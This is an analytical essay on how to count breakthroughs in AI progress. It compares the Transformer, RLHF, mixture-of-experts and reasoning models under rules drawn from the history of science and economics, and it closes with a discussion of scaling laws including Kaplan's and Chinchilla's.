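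Patel (2026), in *The sample efficiency black hole*, doubted that models have become much better at learning from a given amount of data, and thought that developers had mostly broadened and improved the data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also attributes most of the gains to data, but its author, Anson Ho, isn't convinced that the numbers support this explanation. Some studies tried to exclude models trained on other models' outputs, and still found very fast progress.

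### Advances that change what a model does

The several-breakthroughs view has another argument that doesn't depend on where data came from. A compute-equivalent gain G is the solution of

P_old(G × C) = P_new(C)

where C is the compute used with the new method and P is performance on some test. The equation has a solution only if the old method would eventually get there. More compute makes a model a better predictor of text, but a good prediction of what follows a question on the web may well be another question. If extra training of that kind never produces a dependable assistant, then no value of G describes what RLHF added. Measured by loss on web text, RLHF usually makes a model slightly worse, so G would be below 1. Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), accordingly lists RLHF, RLVR and the ability to handle images as changes "not really quantifiable"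 as efficiency.

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) estimated the size of one of these breakthroughs. It fitted a curve relating the pre-training compute of OpenAI's models to their benchmark scores, then used the curve to estimate how much compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, a reasoning model probably built on GPT-4o. On a set of hard science questions, it would have needed about nine times as much. Across the science and mathematics tests, the estimates for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models ranged from 1 to 100 times as much, with a central value of 10. Epoch AI judged this gain plausibly larger than the gain from the Transformer, at least on those benchmarks.

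However, the figure is hard to use for ranking advances. About a tenth of the benchmarks showed essentially no improvement, and OpenAI reportedly found little improvement in personal writing. With extended thinking switched on, Anthropic's model wrote 10 to 20 times as many tokens per answer, so part of the gain comes from compute that the user pays for when the model answers. Where G is very large, the equivalent training run may be impossible because there isn't enough text for it. An efficiency figure for reasoning also applies only to a particular test, so someone who cares about mathematics would rank the same advance very differently against the Transformer than someone who cares about fiction.

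### Sutskever's ages and McGrew's list

Sutskever divides the history by what researchers spent their time on. In the same interview, he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research, when people tried many different ideas, and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, when they mostly enlarged a recipe that already worked. He said these dates were approximate. He thought the field was now returning to research "with big computers" because the text for pre-training (the initial training to predict text) will run out, and because he didn't believe a hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything.

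The Transformer falls in the middle of the first age in this scheme, so it marks no boundary. Sutskever describes the big breakthrough of pre-training as the realisation that combining data, compute and a large network reliably produces results. RLHF and reasoning, two of Morris's four breakthroughs, arrived during the age of scaling, and Sutskever described the move to reinforcement learning as a change from one type of scaling to another. His periods reflect where companies put their money and effort, which is only loosely related to the number of important discoveries. He also has a stake in the matter, since he runs Safe Superintelligence, a company that is betting on new research with less money than its rivals.

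In Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made* (2025), Bob McGrew, a former head of research at OpenAI, counts three fundamental ideas: language models built on Transformers, scaling up their pre-training, and reasoning. He leaves out RLHF because he thinks the training that follows pre-training, apart from reasoning, shapes a model's personality and doesn't raise its intelligence. Morris includes RLHF because it brought a new source of data. The two men disagree about what an advance has to do to be counted.

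### Whether everything later depends on the architecture

Someone who counts one breakthrough can grant most of this and reply that new data and new training goals matter only because the Transformer can absorb them. The 2005 translation system had data from the web but couldn't make much use of it. Millidge himself writes that reinforcement learning began to work on language models partly because the models had become good enough to earn some reward on their own. A model that never solves a problem gets no signal about how to improve. *The Second Half*, an essay by the AI researcher Shunyu Yao, likewise includes massive language pre-training among the ingredients of the recipe that finally worked, along with scale and the idea of reasoning and acting.

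The later advances did need a network of this general kind, but needing an earlier advance doesn't make them part of it. The Transformer needed the attention mechanism of 2014 and the residual connections of 2015, yet few people who count only one breakthrough would credit it to those earlier advances. People who make this reply also overstate the dependence, since hybrid networks that replace most of the attention can learn from the same data.

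More direct evidence comes from cases where results changed while the pre-trained network stayed the same. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on one base model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of gains came from later training and from more compute for reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* finds that the best models improved by about 8 points a year on its index before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. This acceleration only roughly matches the arrival of reasoning models, as OpenAI released the first version of o1 in September 2024. Still, such large gains from the same base model would be hard to explain if everything important had been settled in 2017.

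GPT-3 combined the Transformer with web text in 2020, and o1 came four years later. Greenblatt thinks researchers could probably have used reinforcement learning to train GPT-3 to reason and got interesting results in mathematics. Patel objected that many people were trying to get models to reason in 2022. Greenblatt replied that they lacked compute for experiments, and that the method works only when researchers get many small details right.

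## The view that progress came in many small steps

Greenblatt's remark about small details could apply to the Transformer too. On a third view, people see breakthroughs in AI only because they look at its history from a distance. It holds that different groups invented the Transformer's parts over several years, and that performance rose about as steadily before 2017 as after it. Either claim could be true without the other, since combining old parts can suddenly improve performance, and performance can keep rising steadily through a radical redesign.

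### Where the parts came from

Attention began as a fix for recurrent translation systems, which compressed the whole source sentence into one fixed-length vector and produced the translation from that. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) suspected that the fixed length was a bottleneck, so they let the network search the source sentence again before producing each word. A small feed-forward network scored every source position, and the decoder received an average weighted by those scores. On English-to-French translation, this roughly matched the best phrase-based system, an older kind that assembled translations from statistics about short phrases.

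In January 2016 Cheng, Dong and Lapata (2016), in *Long Short-Term Memory-Networks for Machine Reading*, used attention inside a single text. They kept an LSTM but stored a vector for every word it had read, so that it could look back at them instead of relying on one compressed summary. Five months later Parikh, Täckström and colleagues (2016), in *A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference*, did without the LSTM. Their model judges whether one sentence follows from another. In an optional first step, each word i gives each word j of its own sentence the score

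F(a_i) · F(a_j) + d_{i−j}

Here a_i is the vector for word i, F is a small feed-forward network, and d is a learned number that depends on the distance between the words, with one shared value for all distances above ten. The model then applies a softmax and takes a weighted average. A GPU can process all the words at once.

That is close to the attention in a Transformer. The main difference is that F is the same for both words, so apart from the distance term, the score between "Franklin" and "DNA" is the same in both directions. The Transformer's separate queries and keys remove that restriction. Parikh and colleagues also averaged the word vectors themselves instead of separate values, and did so once rather than in a stack of layers.

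The Transformer's other parts came from earlier work. Its designers used residual connections, from 2015, and layer normalisation, which Ba, Kiros and Hinton introduced in 2016. They also borrowed much of their training recipe, including dropout, a 2014 method that sets random entries to zero during training so that the network doesn't simply memorise its examples.

### What the 2017 paper added

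Jakob Uszkoreit, one of Parikh's co-authors, proposed replacing recurrent networks with self-attention (attention among the words of one text), according to a note in the Transformer paper. The same note credits Noam Shazeer with proposing the division by √d, the multiple heads and the sine pattern for word order. The division is a small change to an existing kind of attention. If the entries of queries and keys are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, a dot product of 64 terms has a standard deviation of 8, and dividing by √64 brings it back to 1. Multiple heads take about as much computation as one large head, because each is narrower.

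Vaswani and colleagues made a fairly specific claim, that theirs was the first model to turn one sequence into another using self-attention alone, with no recurrence or convolution. Several other groups were also trying to avoid the delay of processing positions one at a time. ConvS2S and two earlier designs, ByteNet and the Extended Neural GPU, used convolutions to process all positions at once. Łukasz Kaiser worked on both the Extended Neural GPU and the Transformer. The weakness of the convolutional designs was in connecting distant words. The number of operations needed to connect two words grows in proportion to the distance between them in ConvS2S and with the logarithm of that distance in ByteNet, but is constant in a Transformer.

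On English-to-German translation, the mixture-of-experts system of January 2017 raised the best single-model score by 1.4 points, four months after Google's LSTM system. Five months later, the big Transformer raised it by another 2.4 points. By this rough measure, the Transformer was the larger step, but less than twice as large.

### What happened when the inventors changed a part

Vaswani and colleagues tested several variants of the Transformer, including versions with one attention head, two layers or learned position vectors. Their base model scored 25.8 BLEU on the English–German development set.

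| Change to the base model | BLEU | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Two layers instead of six | 23.7 | −2.1 |
| Word vectors of 256 numbers instead of 512 | 24.5 | −1.3 |
| No dropout | 24.6 | −1.2 |
| One head instead of eight | 24.9 | −0.9 |
| Keys of 16 numbers instead of 64 | 25.1 | −0.7 |
| 32 heads instead of eight | 25.4 | −0.4 |
| Eight layers instead of six | 25.5 | −0.3 |
| Learned position vectors | 25.7 | −0.1 |
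| Feed-forward network twice as wide | 26.2 | +0.4 |

Removing dropout, a borrowed technique, lowered the score more than merging the eight heads, one of the paper's own inventions, into one. For comparison, the base model beat the best earlier single system by 1.3 points, though on a different test text. The result seems to have depended on old parts at least as much as on most of the new ones. Depth also mattered beyond the parameters it adds, since the two-layer network, with 36 million parameters, scored lower than the narrow one, with 28 million.

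The smaller differences may be noise. The table gives one score per variant, and the eight-layer model scored lower than the base model even though it was slightly better at predicting the next word piece. No variant puts recurrence back, which is a more serious problem for anyone who wants to show that the Transformer was many small steps. The one change these trials leave out is Uszkoreit's proposal, the best candidate for a single large idea in the paper. Measuring its effect requires a controlled comparison with an LSTM that has the same borrowed parts.

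### Smooth trends in text prediction

If 2017 was one step among many, graphs of performance shouldn't show a jump there. In an online debate about how suddenly AI might advance, one participant pointed to scores on the Penn Treebank, a standard test of predicting newspaper text. The scores had improved roughly smoothly since at least 2014 and continued at about the same rate through late 2017 and 2018, when the first Transformer language models came out. The participant acknowledged that progress might have sped up after 2017 in a way that the data, which began around 2013, couldn't show. Thomas Kwa, of the AI evaluation group METR, made a similar point about a graph of language models' prediction error over time. He saw no break at the Transformer, only a possible change of slope that might come from a change in how progress was measured.

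The Penn Treebank is a poor benchmark for measuring the Transformer's effect. Its training text has only about a million words, and LSTMs still had the best results on it in 2017 and 2018. A smooth trend in those results mostly reflects improvements in LSTMs.

Any graph of results by year also has a more general problem. Suppose that a model's loss depends on its effective compute,

E = C × G

where C is the compute that its developers spent and G is the compute-equivalent gain of their methods over an old reference method. A graph of loss against time shows only the effect of the product. If C grows fourfold a year (a made-up rate) and a new method multiplies G by seven, the new method is worth about 1.4 years of spending. On a graph with a few scattered points per year, it would look like a good year.

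Developers can also use a better method to save compute. The base Transformer used about a seventh of the compute of Google's LSTM system for German translation, and a graph of the best scores by year would show its higher score but not the compute it saved. C and G are also not independent. Kwa suggested that people invested more in compute partly because Transformers could make better use of it. If so, the Transformer caused some of the growth in C, and subtracting all of that growth would understate the design's contribution.

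A yearly average conceals even more, because it depends only on the two end points. Karpathy, in a post that Willison (2026) quoted, put the cost of training a model as good as GPT-2 at about $43,000 in 2019 and $73 in January 2026. He described this as a 600-fold fall, or about 2.5-fold every year, but a single 600-fold fall in 2022 would have produced the same yearly figure. Better methods also explain only part of the fall. *measuring the dark energy of ai progress* estimates that the price of an arithmetic operation fell about tenfold between 2019 and 2024.

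### Ruthenis and Kwa on how inventions happen

Kwa made his case in a 2025 exchange with Thane Ruthenis, under Ruthenis's post *A Bear Case*. Ruthenis had written that no known way of improving AI would be enough for AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do whatever a person can). A reader suggested that many small changes to language models might together be enough.

Ruthenis answered that small changes accumulate this way only in a continuous search. Evolution can get from one organism to another through small changes to the genome because the organisms in between can also survive. Training a neural network is similar, since the parameters can move gradually from one program to another while the loss falls. He thought inventors had no such gradual path to follow. Nobody arrived at the aeroplane by improving carriages, or at the nuclear bomb by tinkering with TNT. His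 example from AI was the move from fully connected networks, in which every unit feeds every unit of the next layer, to Transformers.

Kwa replied that smooth progress requires many independent sources of improvement, each small once the easy ones are gone, but not a continuous path through the space of designs. He granted that AI might have a moment like the invention of the laser or the telegraph, but said that most technologies don't. He also objected to the example of going from fully connected networks to Transformers, because recurrent networks, LSTMs and residual connections came in between. At most, he argued, the change from LSTM to Transformer could be called a single step.

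Ruthenis then withdrew the claim that inventors have no continuous space to search. He said instead that the best technology for a job often comes from a different line of descent than the technology it replaces, as cars did not descend from horses. Kwa agreed, but said that performance could still improve smoothly. He said the cars of 1910 were only a little better than horses, and early refrigerators contaminated the ice with ammonia. Ruthenis explained this by saying that a new approach starts out promising but bad, people tinker with it, and it comes into use as soon as it is slightly better than the old one. By this point they agreed about most of the history. Ruthenis said that he had been talking about continuity of design all along, while Kwa was mostly interested in continuity of performance.

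Droppo and Elibol's speech models fit Ruthenis's explanation well, since the LSTM was better at small sizes and the Transformer became better as the models grew. A comparison at the size where the two performed equally would make the Transformer look like no advance.

Another commenter in the exchange thought that AI's last clear break was neural machine translation, which from 2014 replaced complicated hand-designed systems with a very different approach that quickly surpassed them. The commenter thought progress since then had come mostly from many smallish improvements, gradual shifts and scale. But in 2014 the system of Bahdanau and colleagues only matched the phrase-based system it was compared with, so even this break did not begin with a jump in performance. The break also included attention, the Transformer's best-known ingredient, so someone who counts neural translation as the break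 and the Transformer as a refinement is placing the boundary just after that ingredient appeared.

### The nanoGPT speedrun

Kwa's main evidence was a public contest called the nanoGPT speedrun. Contestants train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 on a fixed set of web text, using eight H100 GPUs, and the fastest time wins. The May 2024 baseline, a Transformer with 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, took 45 minutes to train. By early 2025 the record was 3 minutes. Kwa counted 21 innovations behind this 15-fold speedup, spread across almost every part of the model and its training. If all 21 had contributed equally, each would have made training about 14% faster.

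According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the record stayed near 3 minutes until July 2025 and then fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds. By March 2026 it was about 1 minute 26 seconds, and METR (2026) had classified all 77 records with the help of an AI model. Changes that METR rated shallow or moderate accounted for about 21-fold of the 31-fold speedup, and deeper ideas accounted for the remaining factor of about 1.5. METR rated one of these deeper ideas, Muon, a breakthrough. Muon is a new rule for updating the parameters, and developers of much larger models later adopted it.

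METR's ratings measure what the contestant contributed rather than how sophisticated the underlying tools are. One contestant set a record by adopting FlexAttention, a newly released software library for attention. METR counts this among the relatively shallow contributions because the contestant mainly had to switch to the library, although the library is sophisticated. By METR's count, ideas that contestants imported accounted for a factor of 6.7, and ideas they invented accounted for a factor of 1.6. In the early records, contestants were largely catching up with years of published research. These records show that a contestant can add improvements one at a time, but not that the improvements were small when first made or that they reached the field at a steady rate.

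The rules also favour small steps. Anyone who beats the record by a second can submit at once, so contestants have little reason to save up their ideas. The list omits failed attempts. The baseline already includes the Transformer, so the contest can't show how large that step was. *measuring the dark energy of ai progress* adds that none of the speedrun's changes is clearly one whose benefit grows strongly with compute.

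In October 2026, *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) cut the contest record from 39.9 seconds to 6.7, a factor of six. All the earlier records since January 2025 had together improved the time by a factor of 5.4. Until the last two, none of them had cut it by more than about 8%. The one before Brunborg's cut it by 41%, but it combined at least half a dozen changes.

Brunborg noticed that the computer's ordinary processors sat mostly idle while the GPUs trained. He used them to build a table from 37 billion tokens of text, showing which tokens tend to follow each short sequence. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them, so it doesn't have to memorise phrases it would see only a few times. On some rare passages, including one from *Moby-Dick*, Brunborg's model has a loss of 0.03 to 0.19, compared with 3.4 to 4.6 for a model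 without hints.

A believer in small steps could reply that the design was hardly new. Counting which words follow which is older than neural language models, an earlier record had already added a table for pairs of tokens, and the record just before Brunborg's used a larger table for longer sequences. The hints also give the model access to far more text than it trains on, and they might help a large model less, since it can store more information itself. These objections concern the design or how widely the trick will be useful, but the improvement in performance was abrupt. Brunborg cut 33 seconds from the previous time of 39.9 seconds, whereas a typical record since January 2025 had cut the time by about 1%, which would have been less than half a second here.

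## Rules for telling one advance from another

Brunborg's hints were an old idea with a large effect, so they would belong on a list of large improvements but not on a list of new ideas. The three views of the Transformer differ in much the same way. People who count one breakthrough point out that engineers built most later systems from the Transformer, or argue, like Gwern, that those systems would not exist without it. People who count several look for new abilities in the models or, like Sutskever, for changes in how researchers spend their time. People who see many small steps trace each design's ideas to earlier work and find few jumps in performance.

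The six rules are idea, descent, counterfactual, size of effect, new capability and change of research practice. Historians, sociologists and economists have debated how most of them apply to older inventions, and their arguments apply fairly well to AI.

### Who discovered oxygen, and when

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn used the discovery of oxygen to show how hard it is to date even a single advance. *Anomaly and the Emergence of Scientific Discoveries*, a chapter of his 1962 book *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, discusses three claimants. Carl Scheele, a Swedish apothecary, was the first to prepare a fairly pure sample, but he published too late to influence anyone. Joseph Priestley collected the gas in 1774 by heating red oxide of mercury. He took it for nitrous oxide, and a year later for ordinary air with less phlogiston than usual (phlogiston was the substance that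 burning bodies supposedly gave off). Antoine Lavoisier also thought in 1775 that it was air, only purer. By 1777 he had decided it was a separate gas, one of the two main constituents of the atmosphere. Even then he believed it contained caloric, a supposed substance of heat that chemists did not fully abandon until the 1860s.

A standard test had misled both men. They mixed two volumes of the gas with one of nitric oxide over water and measured what was left. In those proportions, ordinary air and oxygen both leave about one volume. Much later, Priestley tried four times as much nitric oxide, and almost nothing remained.

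Kuhn concluded that oxygen was discovered between 1774 and about 1777, and that any more exact date is arbitrary, because a discoverer has to recognise both that something exists and what it is, which takes time. The Transformer is a slightly different case, since Vaswani and colleagues knew exactly what they had built. But they presented it as a translation system, and nobody knew how capable or widely useful the design would be until GPT-3 and the vision Transformers. Someone could reasonably date the breakthrough to 2017 or to about 2020.

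### New parts and new arrangements

Under the idea rule, an invention counts as an advance if it contains a component that works on a new principle. This rule misses inventions that combine old components in a new way. *Architectural Innovation* (Henderson and Clark, 1990) is about such inventions. It distinguishes a product's components from its architecture, meaning the way the components work together, and uses this distinction to define four types of innovation.

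| Type | Principles of the components | Links between components | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incremental | same | same | a better blade for a ceiling fan |
| Modular | new | same | a digital telephone dial in place of an analogue one |
| Architectural | same | new | a portable fan, for a maker of ceiling fans |
| Radical | new | new | central air conditioning |

The Transformer was mostly an architectural advance, because its main parts already existed and its inventors connected them without recurrence. Mixture-of-experts looks modular, because engineers replace the feed-forward network and leave the rest of the layer unchanged. RLHF does not fit the scheme if the product is the network, because it changes only parameter values. If the product is the whole training process, RLHF adds a component, the model that predicts people's preferences.

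In *Long-Term Economic Growth and the History of Technology* (2005), the economic historian Joel Mokyr avoids this problem by treating technology as a collection of techniques, each a set of instructions like a recipe. A piano is an object, and what people do with it depends on the techniques of the pianist and the tuner. By this definition, RLHF is a new technique for an existing object. But recipes are easy to alter, and if every altered instruction counts as a new technique, the nanoGPT speedrun alone produced dozens.

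A change that is small by the idea rule can still have large consequences. In the 1970s Xerox's competitors brought out smaller, more reliable copiers that needed little new science. According to Henderson and Clark, Xerox took almost eight years to produce a competitive machine and lost half its market share in that time.

### Lines of descent

Under the descent rule, a system belongs to the same advance as an earlier one if engineers built it from that earlier system. The economic historian Joel Mokyr drew a related distinction in 1990 between microinventions, which are "small, incremental steps that improve, adapt and streamline existing techniques", and macroinventions, which bring "a radical new idea, without a clear precedent" (quoted in Nuvolari 2026, *Innovation as economic history*).

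By that definition the Transformer was not a macroinvention, since Parikh and colleagues had published a mechanism close to its attention a year earlier. But *Economic growth in history and in theory*, Gregory Clark's 1993 review of Mokyr's book, describes macroinventions as unexpected large changes in technique that make many microinventions possible. The Transformer fits that description well. Whether an invention has a precedent is a separate question from how many later improvements it leads to.

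Lines of descent also merge in technology. A chatbot with a mixture-of-experts network descends from the Transformer, from 1991 work on mixtures of experts and from reinforcement learning. If we classify it by its network, there was one breakthrough, which engineers have been improving since, but if we classify it by its methods, there are three lines, two of them older than the Transformer. Tracing who borrowed what from whom gives no reason to prefer either classification.

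An inventor who starts a line of inventions does not deserve all the credit for what follows. *Bottom-up or top-down* describes how the famous inventors of the Industrial Revolution depended on hundreds of lesser-known artisans, whose microinventions made the larger inventions work better and break down less often.

### What would have happened anyway

To apply the counterfactual rule, one chooses a result, estimates how much later it would have arrived without the advance, and counts the advance if the delay exceeds a chosen period. The sociologist Robert Merton studied evidence that such delays are often short. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) wrote that historians had recorded thousands of cases in which scientists independently made similar discoveries, which he called "multiples". In 1961 he had suggested that all discoveries are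 "in principle multiples", even those that only one person made (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*). For example, many of Henry Cavendish's findings were unknown when he died, and other scientists made them again.

If that is right, hardly any advance is indispensable forever, so the rule needs a time limit. But Merton also warned that discoveries are "inevitable" only under conditions that nobody understands well. Historians know who succeeded, but usually not how many others tried. Suppose, for illustration, that ten teams each have an independent 20% chance of solving a problem within a year. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. With nine teams it is still 87%, but with only one it is 20%. Each of the ten teams is nearly dispensable, yet a funder who paid for only one to avoid duplicated effort would probably wait more than a year. ConvS2S and the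 earlier work on attention suggest that several teams were close to something like the Transformer in 2017, though nobody knows how close.

Counterfactual credit doesn't sum to 100%, either. If a chatbot needs both a network like the Transformer and text from the web, removing either one removes the chatbot, so each gets all the credit. If either of two designs would have been enough, removing one makes no difference, so neither gets any. Merton objected to a similar argument, that when several scientists independently make the same discovery, all but one of them are superfluous. He pointed out that other scientists often overlook a discovery the first time, so a repetition may be what brings it into use.

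### Size, abilities and range of use

Under the size rule, an advance counts if its compute-equivalent gain exceeds a threshold on a given test and at a given scale. The rule requires the kind of measurement that Gregory Clark found missing in Mokyr's work. Clark thought the distinction between macro- and microinventions was reasonable, but complained that Mokyr had quantified nothing and that his evolutionary theory of technology was too general to be proved wrong.

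Even with numbers, the result depends a good deal on the choice of model size and test. In Droppo and Elibol's speech experiments, the LSTM did better than the Transformer among small models, so the Transformer fails the size rule there. RLHF fails it when the test is predicting web text, but would do much better if people rated the answers.

Under the capability rule, an advance counts if it lets systems do something the old method could not have done at any practical scale. RLHF arguably qualifies, because it helped turn text predictors into dependable assistants. The case for the Transformer was weak in 2017, when LSTMs could already translate and parse. The result depends largely on how one describes the ability. Systems could translate into German before 2017, for example, but none had reached 28 BLEU. One can present any smooth improvement as a new ability by choosing a score and identifying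 the first system to reach it.

Another standard is range of use. In the 1990s the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg described "general purpose technologies", which spread to most sectors of the economy, keep improving, and make it easier to invent other things. Electricity is a common example. The Transformer has kept improving and has led to many inventions, but spreading through the branches of AI is not the same as spreading through the economy. Banks and hospitals adopt AI software, and the Transformer is a design inside that software. It is to AI roughly what a particular kind of motor is to electricity. It seems more natural to call AI the general purpose technology and the Transformer an important part of it.

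### Changes in how researchers work

X-rays were Kuhn's example of a discovery that changed scientific practice without overturning a theory. In November 1895 Wilhelm Röntgen noticed a screen glowing near his shielded cathode-ray tube when it should have stayed dark. Existing theory allowed another kind of radiation, yet Lord Kelvin at first called X-rays a hoax. Many laboratories used similar tubes, and some must have been producing the rays without knowing it. Physicists now had to shield familiar equipment with lead and repeat experiments they had considered finished.

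Under the practice rule, an advance counts if it makes specialists give up a standard method or redo old work. Whether it counts therefore depends on which specialists are considered. In the same book, Kuhn (1962) wrote that a revolution need seem revolutionary only to people whose paradigms (shared ways of working) it affects. Language researchers gave up most of their work on LSTMs within a few years of 2017. Image researchers had little reason to change until about 2021, and designers of Go programs could carry on as before.

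### Three advances under six rules

Under these rules, the Transformer, mixture-of-experts and RLHF can together count as anywhere from zero to three breakthroughs. Several of the answers could reasonably have gone the other way.

| Rule | Transformer | Mixture-of-experts | RLHF | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea, new components only | No: the main parts are older | No: routers and experts date from 1991 | Doubtful: reinforcement learning is old, the learned model of preferences newer | 0 or 1 |
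| Idea, including new arrangements | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| Descent of the network | Yes | No: it modifies a Transformer layer | No: it adjusts a trained Transformer | 1 |
| Descent of the method | Yes | Yes: a separate line | Yes: a separate line | 3 |
| Counterfactual, with a delay of at least five years | Unclear: rivals were close | Probably not: ordinary networks could do the same at higher cost | Unclear: instruction tuning might have been enough | 0 to 2 |
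| Size of effect | Yes at large scale, no at small | Probably: better predictions for the same computation | No on web text, yes on people's ratings | 1 to 3 |
| New capability | Not in 2017, but yes if range of use counts | No: the same tasks at lower cost | Yes | 1 or 2 |
| Research practice, among language researchers | Yes | Only for people who train very large models | Yes | 2 or 3 |

Two people who both count one breakthrough may mean different ones. Someone who counts by the network's descent would pick the Transformer, while someone who counts by new capability, leaving aside range of use, would pick RLHF.

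### Disputes about words and disputes about facts

Some of these differences are only about what to call a breakthrough. To find out which, people can stop using the word and see what they still disagree about. McGrew left RLHF off his list and Morris put it on his, but each could accept the other's reason as true, so their lists don't show that they disagree about RLHF. If Morris thought that RLHF made models more intelligent, which McGrew denies, they would disagree about a fact, and testing a model before and after RLHF could help settle it.

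Much of the argument between Kwa and Ruthenis also turned out to be about the meanings of words. Gwern and Christiano, however, disagreed about the facts. They expected different things to happen in a world without Transformers, and no definition would change that. Agreeing on a rule doesn't always make the facts easier to find. Even if everyone adopted the counterfactual rule, no one could observe how AI would have developed after 2017 without the Transformer.

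### Letting the purpose choose the rule

The most useful rules for counting advances usually depend on the reason for counting. A prize committee wants to know who had the idea. A company dividing its budget between research and computers needs to know how large an advance's effect is at the scale where it trains its models. A safety team may care more about a new ability than a cheaper way to get an old one, though a large enough fall in price can also be dangerous. A forecaster needs a fixed standard that counts enough past advances for their rate to be informative.

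A classification chosen for a purpose can still fail at it, which partly answers the objection that people can pick whichever purpose gives the count they want. Henderson and Clark chose their four types to explain why established companies struggle with apparently minor innovations. They wrote that the types were matters of degree and that other classifications were possible. But they also argued that architectural changes cause established companies a particular kind of trouble, and compared this claim with the history of companies making alignment equipment for chip production. If those companies had coped easily with such changes, the classification would have failed at its purpose.

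The purpose of a count also rules out some ways of counting. Suppose the past ten years contained one breakthrough by a strict rule and five by a loose one, and a forecaster thinks two more of the loose kind would be enough for superintelligence. At the past rate of one every two years, those would take about four years. Using the strict rate of one every ten years gives twenty years, which is a mistake because it counts past breakthroughs by the strict rule and future ones by the loose rule.

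The sceptic is still partly right, because the purpose of a count doesn't determine the threshold, and a forecaster could defend using either size of effect or counterfactual delay. Someone who settles these questions after seeing the results can make almost any forecast look correct. Yudkowsky's guess of "zero to two" breakthroughs has this problem, since readers can count reasoning models as one of them or leave them out, depending on which makes the guess look right.

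## Scaling laws, mixture-of-experts, instruction tuning and learning from feedback

One can partly judge how much the later advances owe to the Transformer by looking up which kind of network researchers first used for each, and whether anyone has since made it work without a Transformer. These two facts can suggest different answers, because a method may start on one kind of network and become valuable only on another.

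### Scaling laws on recurrent networks

In its simplest form, a scaling law is a power law:

L(x) = (c/x)^α

L is the loss, and x is the number of parameters, the amount of training data or the compute. The constants c and α come from fitting the formula to measurements. Each doubling of x multiplies the loss by 2^−α, so the results fall on a straight line of steepness α when both axes are logarithmic. Many versions also add a floor, like the one Droppo and Elibol fitted for speech.

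The idea of scaling laws is older than deep learning. Theorists in the early 1990s derived power laws for how error should fall as training data grows. In 2001 Michele Banko and Eric Brill trained programs on up to a billion words to choose between easily confused words, such as "then" and "than", and their results also appear to follow a power law.

In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) tested the idea much more widely, using about 50 years of GPU time. They took leading networks from four fields, none of them Transformers, and trained them on portions of a dataset that roughly doubled in size at each step, searching for the best network size each time.

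| Task | Networks | Exponent | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting words | LSTM; recurrent highway network | 0.066 | about 39,000 times as much |
| Predicting characters | recurrent highway network | 0.094 | about 1,600 times |
| Translation | LSTM with attention | 0.128 | about 225 times |
| Speech recognition | LSTM with convolutions; LSTM with attention | 0.299 | about 10 times |
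| Classifying images | residual convolutional network | 0.309 | about 9 times |

The last column follows from the exponents and assumes that the trends continue, for the text tasks far beyond the available data.

Hestness and colleagues measured how quickly error in predicting words falls as training data grows. The exponent was the same, to within about 1%, for LSTMs with two layers, LSTMs with four layers and recurrent highway networks (a different recurrent design). Better designs reduced error by a constant factor without changing the exponent, and they wrote that they had yet to find anything that changed it. If that were true of all designs, the Transformer could only have reduced the data needed by a constant factor. But the word models they compared were all recurrent, so the designs were similar. Droppo and Elibol later compared an LSTM with a Transformer and found different exponents.

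### Kaplan's laws and the Chinchilla correction

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues fitted similar laws to Transformers, with some trends spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. The exponents were 0.076 for parameters, 0.095 for data and 0.050 for compute. Doubling the number of parameters therefore lowers the loss by about 5%, provided there is enough data. The shape of the network had little effect. With the number of parameters fixed, changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss by only a few per cent.

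These formulas let a laboratory decide how to divide its budget between model size and training text before an expensive training run. According to the formulas, a laboratory with ten times as much compute should train a model about 5.4 times as large on only 1.9 times as much text. Developers more or less followed this advice. The large language models GPT-3, Jurassic-1, Gopher and Megatron-Turing NLG, which date from 2020 to 2022, ranged from 175 to 530 billion parameters, but each was trained on 270 to 300 billion tokens.

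The advice turned out to be wrong. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 Transformers with 70 million to 16 billion parameters. One of their three methods was to fit the formula

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, the second term is the cost of a finite model, and the third is the cost of finite training. Their constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

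Gopher, DeepMind's earlier model, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The formula gives 0.05 for its size term and 0.25 for its data term, so by this estimate, limited data added five times as much to its loss as limited size. Hoffmann and colleagues then used about the same compute to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its terms are 0.08 and 0.16, and its predicted loss is 1.94, compared with 1.99 for Gopher. Chinchilla outperformed both Gopher and the 530-billion-parameter Megatron-Turing model on most tests. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, it scored 67.5%, over seven points more than Gopher.

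The best model size N and amount of data D are those that minimise the loss L for a fixed amount of compute, which is about 6ND. The best N grows as compute to the power β/(α+β). The three methods gave exponents of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, so model size and data should grow at about the same rate. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI found that the published constants fitted the experimental data poorly and re-estimated them. With the new constants, Gopher's limited data still adds more than twice as much to its loss as its limited size does.

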